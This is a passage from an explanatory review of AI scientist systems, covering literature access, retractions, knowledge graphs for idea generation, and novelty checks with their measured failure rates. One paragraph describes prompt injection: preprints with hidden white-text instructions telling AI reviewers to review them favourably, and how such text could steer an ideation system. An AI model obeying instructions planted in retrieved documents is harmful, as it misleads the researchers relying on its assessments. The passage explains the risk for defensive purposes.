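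The agents also couldn't check their results against those papers. A claim that a result is new therefore means only that the system found no match in the literature it could access. Gusev and Bernal Neira count a source as searched only if an agent has retrieved and read it. This rule guards against citations from memory, which early chat models often invented. An audit of 1,814 references in 49 papers by a 2026 system that checks its references found no invented ones. This is an improvement, but the audit can't identify relevant papers that the system never opened.

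Gusev and Bernal Neira object when work that counts as part of the public record is paywalled or closed to machines, though they accept that companies may keep research private. They argue that a growing share of research will bypass such papers, and that journals should open them to every reader, human or software.

The argument describes well what happens during an agent's run, but it goes too far in treating closed papers as lost to research. People with subscriptions still read them, and many of the papers have a free preprint or at least an informative abstract. The study didn't measure how many ideas the agents missed for lack of access. Making the literature free to read would also require another way to pay for the journals' work. In the meantime, Jaradeh and Auer recommend that universities connect agents to their own subscriptions where the contracts allow it, with a warning whenever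 an agent fails to open a relevant paper.

Under those contracts, permission to read an article doesn't necessarily cover bulk downloading or sending the text to an outside AI company. Some databases are harder to access than the papers they list. Web of Science and Scopus, two large citation indexes, charge for access by software. Jaradeh and Auer note that many specialised repositories, such as the ICSD database of crystal structures, offer no automated access at all. A materials science system may therefore have access to much less of its field's research than a machine learning system.

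Open services also have conditions. Commercial projects don't have to sign an agreement with arXiv, but the licence on most of its papers doesn't let other services redistribute them, so a tool built on their full text must send readers to arXiv for downloads. One version of the *Semantic Scholar API* licence lets users "access and display" the API's data but forbids them to share an API key outside their organisation. A research group can work within these terms, but a company that wants to sell access to its own copy of the literature may need separate permission.

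### Newer papers have had less checking

Other researchers have had the least time to test the newest papers. As an invented example, suppose that researchers find half of the remaining errors in the literature every two years. The share still undetected after t years is then 2^(−t/2), which is 84% at six months and 12.5% at six years. A system that favours recent papers will therefore build on more undetected errors, even if new papers contain no more errors than older ones did when they were published.

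Older papers can also contain undetected flaws. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a widely used result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010, and that researchers found a gap in its proof only thirteen years later. There is now a new, computer-checked proof.

Accepting only peer-reviewed papers can reduce noise in search results, but it can also exclude recent work. Jaradeh and Auer cite an evaluation in which filters for peer review and journal impact removed 35% of the noise without losing relevant studies. That task was screening papers for systematic reviews, which mostly collect established evidence. In ideation, the same filter would remove paper B and probably most of the literature from the past few months, so the system would be reliable only about the field as it stood a year ago.

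Stored copies can also miss retractions and withdrawals. arXiv publishes withdrawal notices on the same schedule as new papers, so a system that checks it live can learn of one within days, while a system using a quarterly copy may keep treating the withdrawn paper as sound for three months. Jaradeh and Auer report that agents have cited retracted preprints on climate change as definitive evidence. Records like ScholarStack's help because they link each conclusion to its sources, which makes it possible to identify what needs rechecking when a source is retracted or withdrawn.

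Cheap machine-written papers make the problem larger. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an estimate that software can produce a conference submission for about $2, whereas a careful review takes an expert several hours. The builders of a system called ScientistTwo generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read 33 of them. Some of this work is good, so excluding all machine-written papers would lose real results. They also can't be excluded reliably, because rewording defeats detectors of machine-written text and the detectors also flag papers that people wrote themselves. Having several models vet each paper adds less protection than it seems to. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to about two independent votes, because similar models miss the same errors.

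Papers can also contain text meant to influence a model. Retrieved text enters the same input as the developer's instructions, so a model may follow a command hidden in a paper in white type or tiny print. In 2025, journalists found preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to review them favourably. An author could use the same trick to make an ideation system treat a weak method as the standard baseline. Removing invisible text would stop the crudest attempts, but exaggerated claims in an ordinary abstract can still mislead models, which tend to treat plausible documents as true.

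Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that researchers also write for AI readers by publishing a short record of each claim, with its assumptions, a link to the proof or code, and a statement of who or what has checked it. An ideation system could then distinguish a computer-checked theorem from a result that no person has read. The statements about checking would need independent verification, because authors would otherwise have a reason to overstate them.

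Until such records exist, how much checking a new paper needs depends on how the system will use it. If paper A describes the same deletion method as a draft idea, the draft is a duplicate even if paper A's experiments are flawed, so the system should take the preprint into account at once. The system should test paper B's claim to use half as much memory as rule R before making the method a project's baseline, and running its code on a small model may be enough. Paper C needs the most checking, because the proposed experiments make sense only if half the layers barely use their cache. Repeating that measurement on one model would take far less work than building a project on a wrong result.

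## What do knowledge graphs add, and how are they kept current?

A literature search returns a list of papers and leaves the model to work out how they relate. A knowledge graph stores the relations in advance, so software can search it for combinations of concepts that nobody has published. But missing papers do more harm in a graph used this way than in a list. If a graph lacks last month's papers, a connection made in one of them looks like a gap in the literature, and a system may propose it as a new idea.

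### How software builds a graph from papers

Most knowledge graphs consist of triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (compression, shrinks, cache). *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a medical graph from 10,014,314 abstracts published from 1975 to 2023, processing them in date order, one day at a time.

1. Find the entities. A tagging tool marks genes, diseases, chemicals, genetic variants, species and cell lines in an abstract, and gives different names for the same thing one identifier.
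2. Extract the relations. A language model chooses from 12 relations, such as "treat" or "inhibit", to link pairs of entities. It does this several times, and the share of runs that produce a triple becomes the triple's confidence score. The software drops triples that score below 0.6.
3. Attach the source. Each triple carries the abstract's identification number and date.
4. Merge duplicates. If the graph already contains the triple, the software adds the new source, updates the date and raises the confidence.
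5. Resolve conflicts. If the graph links the same two entities by a different relation, the model chooses one relation and the software discards the other.

In one example, a triple extracted with a confidence of 0.7 is extracted again with 0.9, and the merged score is 0.97. This matches 1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.9), the probability that at least one of two independent extractions is right. But papers often repeat one another's claims, and the score measures how consistently the model extracts a claim, not whether the claim is true. A false claim extracted from three abstracts with a confidence of 0.7 each time would score 0.973.

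The finished graph has 156,275 entities and 2,971,384 triples. Only 34.68% of the abstracts produced a triple. Two experts checked a sample of the triples, and each rated just over 86% of them as correct or likely correct.

The software can also merge too little or too much. If it treats "Transformer" and "vanilla Transformer" as different methods, it splits the evidence about one method between two nodes. Merging everything with the same name creates false connections. *Toward Auto-Research* (2026) gives the example of "mechanism", which means a solver step in a paper on circuits and a feature transformation in a paper on aligning images.

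### From a missing link to a proposal

In the cache example, a small graph might contain these triples.

| Head | Relation | Tail | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | takes up | memory | Older papers |
| Compression | shrinks | cache | Paper B (June) |
| Compression | saves | memory | Paper B (June) |
| Compression | outperforms | rule R | Paper B (June) |
| Layers | differ in their use of | cache | Paper C (August) |

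"Compression" and "layers" are both linked to "cache" but have no direct link. Software can find such pairs by checking which of a concept's neighbours are not linked to each other. It then adds the two triples and their sources to the prompt and asks the model for an idea that connects them. The model might propose compressing the cache more heavily in the layers that barely use it. The pair fits Swanson's pattern of unlinked findings, and the graph search also brings in paper C, which the vector search in the first section missed.

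A missing edge is weak evidence of a research opportunity, though. The combination may be untried, but it may also have failed without the result being published, the extraction may have missed it, or the paper may be newer than the graph. There are also too many missing edges to try them all. *Toward Auto-Research* argues against picking pairs of papers at random, because nothing then checks whether a method from one can work in the other.

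More specific relations help narrow the choice. *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of AI methods from 1,030,314 papers, with seven relations that include "extends", "improves" and "replaces". For every relation except "background", a language model extracts quotations from the citing paper about the problem a method solves, how it works and its trade-offs. The software deletes the edge if the quotations don't appear word for word in the paper. A system that found a "replaces" edge from compression to rule R would learn that its baseline is out of date, which it might not learn from a list of similar abstracts.

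### Deep Ideation

In *Deep Ideation* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a model revises an idea as it moves through a network of keywords. Zhao, Lin and colleagues built the network by extracting three or four keywords from each of 107,443 papers from major AI conferences and linking any two that appeared in the same paper.

1. Explore. The system starts with a keyword and looks up its neighbours, up to a limit that worked best at 12. GPT-4o-mini summarises how earlier papers connected each pair.
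2. Expand. The model adds one neighbour to the set and writes a proposal with a background, an idea and a rough plan. A separate critic model scores it from 1 to 5 for novelty and feasibility. If novelty is low, the prompt suggests a keyword further away in the network, and if feasibility is low, a closer one.
3. Evolve. Once the set is full, at four keywords in the best setting, the model decides whether to swap a keyword or rewrite the proposal.

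A log called the Idea Stack keeps every keyword set, proposal and score, and the system includes it in later prompts so that the model doesn't repeat itself. The critic is Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,278 examples made from public peer reviews. For these examples, a language model wrote out the reasoning a reviewer might follow.

The Deep Ideation paper reports a 10.67% improvement in quality in its abstract and 10.25% in its main text. Both figures are relative gains in the average of two ratings, novelty and feasibility, that five language models gave after reading the proposals. Nobody ran the proposed experiments. Deep Ideation averaged 3.82 out of 5 and the best rival system, ResearchAgent, averaged 3.47, a gap of about 0.35 points, or 10.1%. The gap may be larger, because ResearchAgent's overall feasibility score of 3.47 doesn't match its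 feasibility scores in the four areas of AI tested, which average 3.27.

Human raters also preferred Deep Ideation, with 54 researchers giving it an average of 3.69, compared with 3.31 for ResearchAgent and 3.66 for accepted conference papers. Matching the accepted papers is less impressive than it looks, because a model had condensed each one into a short proposal and left out the experiments, which are much of the reason that reviewers accept a paper.

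These scores don't show what the network contributed, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version without it. Removing the critic lowered the models' average rating from 3.82 to 3.59, a drop equal to about two thirds of the lead over ResearchAgent. Removing the evolve step lowered it to 3.71. The critic also scores the same two qualities as the final judges, so some of the gain may come from repeatedly revising towards what such judges rate highly.

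The search only adds a keyword that has appeared in a paper with one already in the set, so it favours combinations that already exist. One sample proposal aligns a model with people's preferences using noise contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from noise. The proposal cites an earlier paper that used the technique on language models. Anything new has to come from the full combination of keywords or from the details of the plan.

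### Shared graphs built on OpenAlex

Other teams have built general graphs that many AI scientist systems could share. *SciAtlas* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from OpenAlex's records, removed papers without a usable abstract, and linked the remaining 43 million to their authors, institutions, topics and keywords. The graph has 157 million entities and 3 billion triples across 26 disciplines.

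To search it, the software matches the query to some starting nodes and spreads relevance outwards from them. At each step, the score of node v becomes

α q(v) + (1 − α) Σ r(u) P(v | u),

where q(v) is v's share of the starting score, r(u) is the current score of a neighbour u, and P(v | u) is the share of u's score that passes to v. The constant α sets how much of the score returns to the starting nodes.

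If the edges in the small graph above have equal weights, α = 0.5 and memory starts with the whole score, then after one step cache and compression have 0.25 each and layers has nothing. After the second step, layers has 0.04, which it gets through cache because it has no direct link to memory. Paper C could enter the results this way. If cache had 300 neighbours instead of three, layers would get only 0.0004, so the software limits how many neighbours it follows.

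The starting weights can put new papers at a disadvantage because they have few citations. SciAtlas multiplies a matching paper's weight by 1 + γ log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_max), where c is its citation count, c_max is the highest count nearby and γ is a constant. If γ is 1, the most-cited paper starts with twice the weight of an equally good match with no citations. A developer who wants current ideas could set γ to zero.

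Qiao and colleagues hid direct links and tested whether SciAtlas's search could recover them from indirect ones. They scored the top 20 results from 0 to 1, with more credit for correct results near the top. SciAtlas scored 0.51 and the best rival 0.18. When they gave the systems only older literature and checked the results against later papers' citations, the lead was much smaller, 0.66 to 0.60. The second test is closer to ideation, because a system proposing research has to anticipate links that nobody has made yet.

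*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a graph built from about 269 million OpenAlex records and 2.6 million full papers from arXiv. The graph links papers to authors, concepts, datasets and models, and stores the text around each citation. In one example, a paper cites two older papers that don't cite each other, one on the Inception neural network design and one on Highway Networks. The stored text describes both designs as ways for information to bypass parts of a network, a connection that the papers' titles and keywords don't show.

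Five agents maintain this graph. The first looks for errors and gaps and lists repairs. The second searches other databases and full papers for the right information. The third standardises names, so that "ImageNet dataset" and "Image Net" don't become separate nodes. The fourth edits the graph, and the fifth reviews the edits and sets doubtful ones aside for a person to check.

In a trial on 1,000 records, the agents raised a completeness score from 0.965 to 1.000 and a correctness score from 0.951 to 0.997. Accuracy on 100 questions about how papers relate rose from 70% to 88%. The trial covered a tiny part of the graph, and it measured how well the agents repair records more than how well they keep the graph up to date. An agent that looks for faults in existing records can find a wrong date or a missing abstract, but it may not notice a paper that was never added to the graph.

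### Graphs for a single field

A graph of one field can use more precise relations. SciAgents, by Alireza Ghafarollahi and Markus Buehler, generates hypotheses about biologically inspired materials. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes it as several agents working with a large graph of scientific concepts. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), the graph is ontological, meaning that it defines kinds of things and how they relate, and the agents reason over it to ground their hypotheses in knowledge of the field.

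SciAgents did poorly in the Deep Ideation study, where human raters gave it an average of 3.09. All the topics were in AI, so the score is weak evidence of how well it performs on materials topics.

*Hypothesis Generation for Materials Discovery and Design* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o extracts keywords from a design goal and its constraints. The system looks these up in MatKG, a large public graph of materials science, and adds the matching materials and their properties to the prompt of the agent that writes the hypothesis. For a goal such as a light, heat-resistant alloy, this could supply candidate materials that the model would not have recalled, but only those already in MatKG.

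### Does a graph beat plain text?

*Graph2Idea* (Li, Tu and Han, 2026) compared the two directly. Its system starts from one paper, retrieves 12 related ones and adds up to three references from each. A language model turns the titles and abstracts into triples, and the software selects up to four groups of at most 40 triples each. The model plans research directions from each group using four strategies, such as transferring a mechanism to a new problem, and then writes up to 32 ideas in total.

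They ran it on 40 papers from a 2024 language technology conference. Novelty is the share of ideas that a model did not find in any earlier paper. The other columns give the share that won at least five comparisons in a tournament.

| Version | Novelty | Quality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Papers as plain text, no graph | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Graph, no planning of directions | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

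Replacing the graph with plain text lowered novelty by two percentage points, while removing the planning step lowered it by five. With at most 1,280 ideas per version, a two-point gap would often occur by chance. DeepSeek-v4-flash both wrote and judged the ideas, and no people rated them.

Wu and colleagues got a much larger effect with *Intern-Atlas*. They gave one idea generator 100 research questions and changed only its source of background knowledge. Ten researchers with AI expertise, who had also chosen the questions, compared the proposals without knowing which source each used. They preferred proposals based on the graph to those based on keyword search of the same papers 81% of the time, and to those based on OpenAlex 82% of the time.

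The size of the graph may explain part of the difference. Graph2Idea's graph covers about 50 papers, and a modern model can probably work out how 50 abstracts relate by reading them, but it can't read a million papers. The *Intern-Atlas* generator was also designed to use patterns in the graph, such as problems that no method has solved, and it was compared with simple keyword matching. A stronger text search with the same kind of planning might narrow the gap.

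Graphs appear to help most when the answer depends on several papers. When Qiao and colleagues added links from SciAtlas to OpenScholar, a literature question-answering system, its citation score rose from 49.7 to 56.2 in biomedicine and from 39.4 to 47.4 in neuroscience. Correctness improved only slightly on two of the tasks that needed a single paper. For those, plain retrieval takes fewer resources and keeps more detail. The triple (compression, shrinks, cache) leaves out how much memory the method saves, on which models, and how much accuracy is lost, so a system should still read paper B before designing an experiment.

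Much of the evidence that graphs improve ideas comes from language models acting as judges, and it is weaker than the blind human comparisons. Only language models judged the idea-generation test in which SciAtlas scored 7.38 out of 10 and The AI Scientist scored 7.12. *Intern-Atlas* also reports scores of 7.20 with the graph and 6.15 with keyword search, but the evaluator uses the same graph and may favour ideas built from it.

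Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, show that a judge can go wrong when it reads only the final text of an idea. They took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving it access to literature didn't prevent this. A graph that helps a model write more convincing proposals could therefore raise their scores without improving the research.

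### How a graph goes out of date

In *PrimeKG-CL*, Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the June 2021 release of a large biomedical graph, which had 8.1 million edges, with a version they rebuilt from nine source databases in July 2023. About 11% of the old edges (889,012) had been removed, and 5.83 million new ones made up 45% of the later graph. A system searching the 2021 version for missing links in 2023 could have mistaken any of the new edges for an open question.

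Some of the changes reflected databases reorganising their categories rather than new discoveries, and the comparison couldn't detect changes in databases that Radwan and colleagues didn't query again. One source releases new gene annotations monthly, while another revises its links between diseases and symptoms quarterly, so different parts of a graph can have different effective cutoffs.

Extraction adds further delay. A graph built from OpenAlex can't include a paper before OpenAlex does, and the builders then have to extract the paper's concepts and merge them. SciAtlas is updated only periodically, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can delay the inclusion of new work in fast-moving fields.

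A fixed schema, the list of allowed entity types and relations, can exclude a new idea even when the paper reporting it arrives on time. MedKGent's six entity types have no obvious place for a surgical technique or for the thickness of blood, the middle link in Swanson's argument about fish oil. None of its 12 relations means "has no effect on", so the graph can't record that a drug failed in a trial. The builders can add relations by changing the prompt, but someone first has to notice that one is missing, and the software would have to reread older abstracts to fill it in.

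Outdated edges are harder to spot than missing papers. MedKGent keeps one relation for each pair of entities, so if a chemical treats a disease at a low dose and causes it at a high one, the graph keeps only one of those facts. When a new finding replaces an old one, the reader can't tell from the edge that the field's view has changed.

Some systems also train a model on the graph to predict missing links, and that model can become outdated as the graph changes. Radwan and colleagues updated several such models with newer data. One, DistMult, ranked links still valid far above deleted ones, by a factor of about 11 on their accuracy measure. Another, RotatE, was more accurate overall but barely separated the two, which suggests it retained outdated links along with valid ones.

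### Dated edges and incremental updates

One remedy is to store a date with each relation and keep both old and new versions. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (Han, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system called TG-RAG. In the cache example, the graph would hold both (rule R, best method for, cache, 2025) and (compression, best method for, cache, June 2026). The system identifies the period a question concerns and gives relations from other periods a score of zero. It also writes summaries for each month, quarter and year, and after an update it rewrites only the affected ones.

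Han and colleagues tested it on 480 transcripts of company earnings calls. They indexed those from 2020–2023, added the 96 from 2024, and asked questions about both periods. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against known correct ones, and the table shows the results after the update. GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG2 are graph systems without dated edges.

| System | Tokens used for the update | Correct, older questions | Correct, newer questions |
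|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | – | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| GraphRAG | 37.8 million | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| LightRAG | 7.2 million | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| HippoRAG2 | 1.1 million | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| TG-RAG | 3.6 million | 58.7% | 61.7% |

The graphs without dates did little better than plain retrieval, so the advantage seems to come from handling time rather than from the graph alone. TG-RAG's score on older questions fell only from 59.9% to 58.7% after the update. The update used less than a tenth of the tokens GraphRAG needed to regenerate all its summaries.

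Scientific claims are harder to date than company results. A revenue figure applies to a particular quarter, but a paper's date shows only when someone made a claim, not when a better one replaced it. A system therefore needs later papers, or a relation such as "replaces", to work out that rule R is obsolete.

Even an efficient update takes a lot of computation. TG-RAG used about 11 tokens for each token of new text. At that rate, indexing the full text of October's 42,152 arXiv submissions would take around 7 billion tokens, assuming 15,000 tokens per paper. Indexing only the abstracts would use far fewer tokens but would lose much of the papers' detail.

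Adding a paper need not take more work as the graph grows. *Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a collection of about 1.4 billion claims in which each claim from a new paper either joins an identical existing entry or creates a new one. The software processes only the entries that the paper adds or matches, so the paper becomes searchable without a rebuild. But it never rewrites existing matches, so an early mistake in merging could persist until someone repairs it.

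Removing outdated facts needs a separate step. *DIAL-KG* (2026) marks them as deprecated and keeps their evidence and dates, so a system can exclude rule R as a baseline while using the record of why people abandoned it. *From Static Bibliometrics to Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proposes saving a version of the whole graph at each weekly or monthly update, which would let a researcher run a time-split test on the graph as it stood on a past date. It also reduces the weight of older edges, which suits fast-changing methods but could give too little weight to an old theorem that is still true.

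Frequent updates also tend to be more accurate. *EMERGE* (2025) tested how well models update a graph from new text and found that they generally did worse with older graphs, especially at adding new entities and retiring old facts. Between updates, a system can search a live database for any pair of concepts it plans to connect.

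## Can a system tell whether its idea has already been published?

A language model can usually recognise a duplicate idea when the earlier paper is in its input. Finding that paper is much harder, and no search can prove that no such paper exists.

### The steps of a novelty check

Take the duplicate from the cache example, a small network that predicts which cache entries to delete. A thorough novelty check has six steps.

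1. Break the idea into parts. The problem is the memory that long documents need, the mechanism is a network that predicts which entries the model will use later, and the setting is a language model reading long documents.
2. Generate synonyms. Other researchers might write "eviction" or "pruning" instead of "deletion".
3. Search for the combinations. Three names for the mechanism and two for the problem make six queries.
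4. Rerank the results so that papers sharing the most parts with the idea come first.
5. Compare the idea with each of the top papers, part by part.
6. Decide. Paper A shares all three parts, so the idea is a duplicate. Paper B has the same problem and setting but compresses the entries, so it doesn't count against the idea.

The synonyms come from the model's frozen knowledge, so the model can learn a newer term for "deletion" only if one of the first search results uses that term.

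Scideator (Radensky, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) is a tool of this kind for computer scientists who develop ideas with a language model. It reduces each paper and idea to short phrases, called facets, that describe its purpose, mechanism and evaluation. To check an idea, it collects candidate papers through keyword queries, guesses at likely titles, and a search that matches the idea's full text against passages in papers. It uses embeddings to cut the candidates to 100. A language model then ranks these by how many facets they share with the idea and keeps the top ten. The model classifies the idea as novel or not novel, guided by examples that two of the researchers labelled.

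Under Scideator's definition, an idea is novel if it differs from the retrieved papers in at least one core facet, combines facets in a new way, or applies them in a new domain. This definition is lenient, and the adjustment to rule R would count as novel under it.

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical version, a novelty agent that splits a hypothesis into an intervention, a target, a measured outcome and an organism. For Swanson's hypothesis, these would be fish oil, Raynaud's syndrome, the time before an attack, and humans. With five names for fish oil and three for Raynaud's, the agent would have 15 combinations to search for in each database. It sorts the results by whether the title and abstract mention the intervention, the target or both. When it has the full text of a promising paper, it also looks for sentences that contain both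 terms, because a paper can mention fish oil and Raynaud's in separate sections without connecting them.

An agent in Weidener and colleagues' system gives each idea one of five verdicts: identical, subset (narrower than an existing study), superset (broader), near miss or novel. These are more useful than a yes or no because a researcher would drop an identical study but might keep a broader one and cite the earlier work. The accuracy of the verdicts is unknown because Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the system's data analysis agent.

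*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine learning theory. Its literature agent assumes that the central claim is already known, where most checks assume the opposite, and looks for the evidence. It labels each claim open, partial, known or equivalent known. The last label presumably covers results that exist in another form, which are common in mathematics. If a claim is labelled known or equivalent known, the system has to reformulate it or show that the earlier result doesn't cover it.

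This sceptical default should make the agent search harder, but a failed search still isn't evidence of novelty. Abdelmoneum and colleagues acknowledge that their system may miss earlier work and leave measuring its performance to future studies.

### Established ideas that passed as new

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used the first version of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, to research ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They supplied two example ideas they knew weren't new. The system added ten of its own, checked all 12 against Semantic Scholar and labelled every one novel.

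At least four of the ideas were established techniques. One was micro-batching, which splits the data for each training step into smaller pieces. Another was e-fold cross-validation, a recent way to save computation when testing a model, which Beel and colleagues had supplied themselves. The system should have caught this one easily, because Semantic Scholar listed papers that used the same unusual name. It missed those papers again when it looked for references for the write-up. Across its seven finished manuscripts, only five of 34 references dated from 2020 or later.

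Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keyword matching. The test covered one topic and an early version of the system, which had occasionally rejected ideas in the team's earlier trials. The test is good evidence that the check could fail on easy cases, but 12 ideas are too few to estimate how often.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran a larger test in which 13 experts in language processing looked specifically for copying in 50 documents. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, and four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 36, all new proposals, using Si and colleagues' software on 12 topics that the experts knew well. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method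 was a mixture of two or three earlier papers.

For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the authors of the earlier papers and adjusted the score if they disagreed.

| Score | All claims | Confirmed by the earlier authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (direct copy) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| 4 (combined borrowing) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Total | 18 of 50 (36%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

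The totals differ partly because some authors couldn't be reached. With only 50 documents, the true confirmed rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%.

One of Si and colleagues' four examples scored 5. It proposed estimating a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper. The rest of the method also matched, and the paper's authors agreed. Reviewers in the original study hadn't noticed, probably because they were rating novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source. Every document that scored 5 had also passed an automatic check against Semantic Scholar, but in Si and colleagues' software that check removes only about 1% of proposals.

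Gupta and Pruthi told experts to assume copying, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the earlier authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't ask experts to search human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether people would have done better.

But 24% is probably an underestimate of how many ideas were stale. The experts considered only papers available up to April 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training cutoff, so the study left out ideas that repeated newer papers. The experts also had limited time to search.

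### Finding the paper is harder than recognising it

To find out where automatic checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 papers as a disguised proposal. They then tested whether two models could detect the copying under three conditions.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
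| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o's lead in the last row may come from having written the disguised versions. The first two rows allow a rough estimate of how often the search worked. The chance of detecting a copy is

P(detect) = P(find the source) × P(recognise it once found).

If the models recognize a source as easily after a search as when they are given it, Claude's search found the source in 58% of cases (51.3/88.8) and GPT-4o's in 77%. Most of Claude's errors therefore come from failing to find the source.

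These were favourable conditions. The 480 papers came from Semantic Scholar's own search results, so all of them were in the database, but a paper from last week might not be. Each proposal also copied a single paper, whereas a system trying to be original may blend several. However, Gupta and Pruthi allowed only five rounds of searching, half as many as the usual pipeline.

On a smaller set of 36 proposals, neither OpenScholar nor the plagiarism checker Turnitin detected any copying. Turnitin mainly searches for matching text, which thorough rewording removes, and OpenScholar was built to answer questions.

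Reranking can matter as much as the search. Radensky and colleagues tested Scideator on 58 ideas with known earlier work. They used the same classifier throughout and changed only how the system chose its ten papers.

| How the system chose the papers | Ideas classified as not novel |
|---|---|
| Full system, ranked by shared facets | 89.66% |
| Ranked by general relevance | 13.79% |
| Ranked by embedding similarity | 10.34% |
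| Passage search only | 8.62% |
| Keyword search only | 5.17% |

A ranking by general relevance can fill all ten places with papers on the same topic as the idea and leave out the one that uses the same mechanism. The result shows that ranking by facets helps the system catch duplicates. But every idea in this test had been published, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how many new ideas the system would reject by mistake.

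The second test contained 26 novel ideas and 17 that weren't, and every classifier received the same ten papers for each idea. Scideator's best prompt was right 81% of the time and The AI Scientist's 47%. Calling every idea novel without checking would have scored 60%. Two of Scideator's developers decided the correct answers, judging each idea only against the papers retrieved for it. They also labelled the examples in Scideator's prompt, which gave it an advantage over the others.

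### What a filter leaves behind

Even a fairly good check lets some duplicates through. Suppose an AI scientist system proposes 100 ideas, of which 30 are already published, and the check catches 70% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the new ones. Of the 72 ideas that pass, 9 are already published.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already published | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| New | 7 | 63 | 70 |
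| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Of the 72 ideas that pass, nine are stale, or 12.5%. The check has cut the share of duplicates by more than half, at a cost of seven good ideas. In general, if p is the share already published, s the share of those that the check catches and f the share of new ideas that it wrongly rejects, the stale share among the ideas that pass is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

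The result depends heavily on p. In a crowded field where half the ideas are already published, 25% of the ideas that pass the same check would be stale. The 70% detection rate is close to GPT-4o's 68.5% in Gupta and Pruthi's test. The 10% false rejection rate is a guess, because neither that study nor the Scideator paper reports how many new ideas its checker wrongly rejects.

An average catch rate can also hide poor performance on recent papers. Suppose 20 of the 30 duplicates repeat older papers and 10 repeat papers from the past two months. If the check catches 85% of the older group and 40% of the recent group, it still catches 21 in total. But six of the nine duplicates it misses repeat recent work, which is where a model with frozen knowledge most needs help. A developer should therefore measure the catch rate separately for new papers, for example by disguising some of last month's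 papers and running them through the check.

A second check will tend to miss the same papers as the first if both search the same database with similar queries. If their errors were independent, the second check would cut the nine remaining duplicates to about three, while rejecting another six new ideas. When the checks miss the same papers, more than three duplicates would probably remain. Using a different database or search method for the second check would make its errors more independent.

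### How well models rate novelty

Many systems search for duplicates and also ask a language model to score how novel an idea is. Bao and colleagues made the largest comparison of such scores with scientists' opinions. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

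Three models then rated the hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The models scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas down harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened their range.

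OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, the only model tested that could search the web, was the best judge of novelty. When asked directly which of two hypotheses was more novel, its choice matched the scientist's 61% of the time, compared with 55% for DeepSeek R1 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Search may explain the difference, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Even if search helps a model judge ideas, it won't necessarily help it generate better ones.

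People disagree about quality too. In a separate set of conference reviews, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The web-search judge's 61% looks respectable by comparison, although the tasks were different. But the judges' preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings scored higher, reaching 69% for novelty in biology and 64% in social science.

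An expert can find a hypothesis obvious even if nobody has published it, so these novelty ratings measure something different from whether an idea is already in print. This explains how models can recognise a copied paper almost 90% of the time when they have both texts, yet agree only weakly with scientists about novelty. A developer can rely on a model more to check whether a particular paper already contains an idea than to score the idea's novelty out of ten.

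Model judges may also favour ideas written by models. Bao and colleagues had models score hypotheses from models and from human authors for novelty on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so their ratings can't show which kind was more novel.

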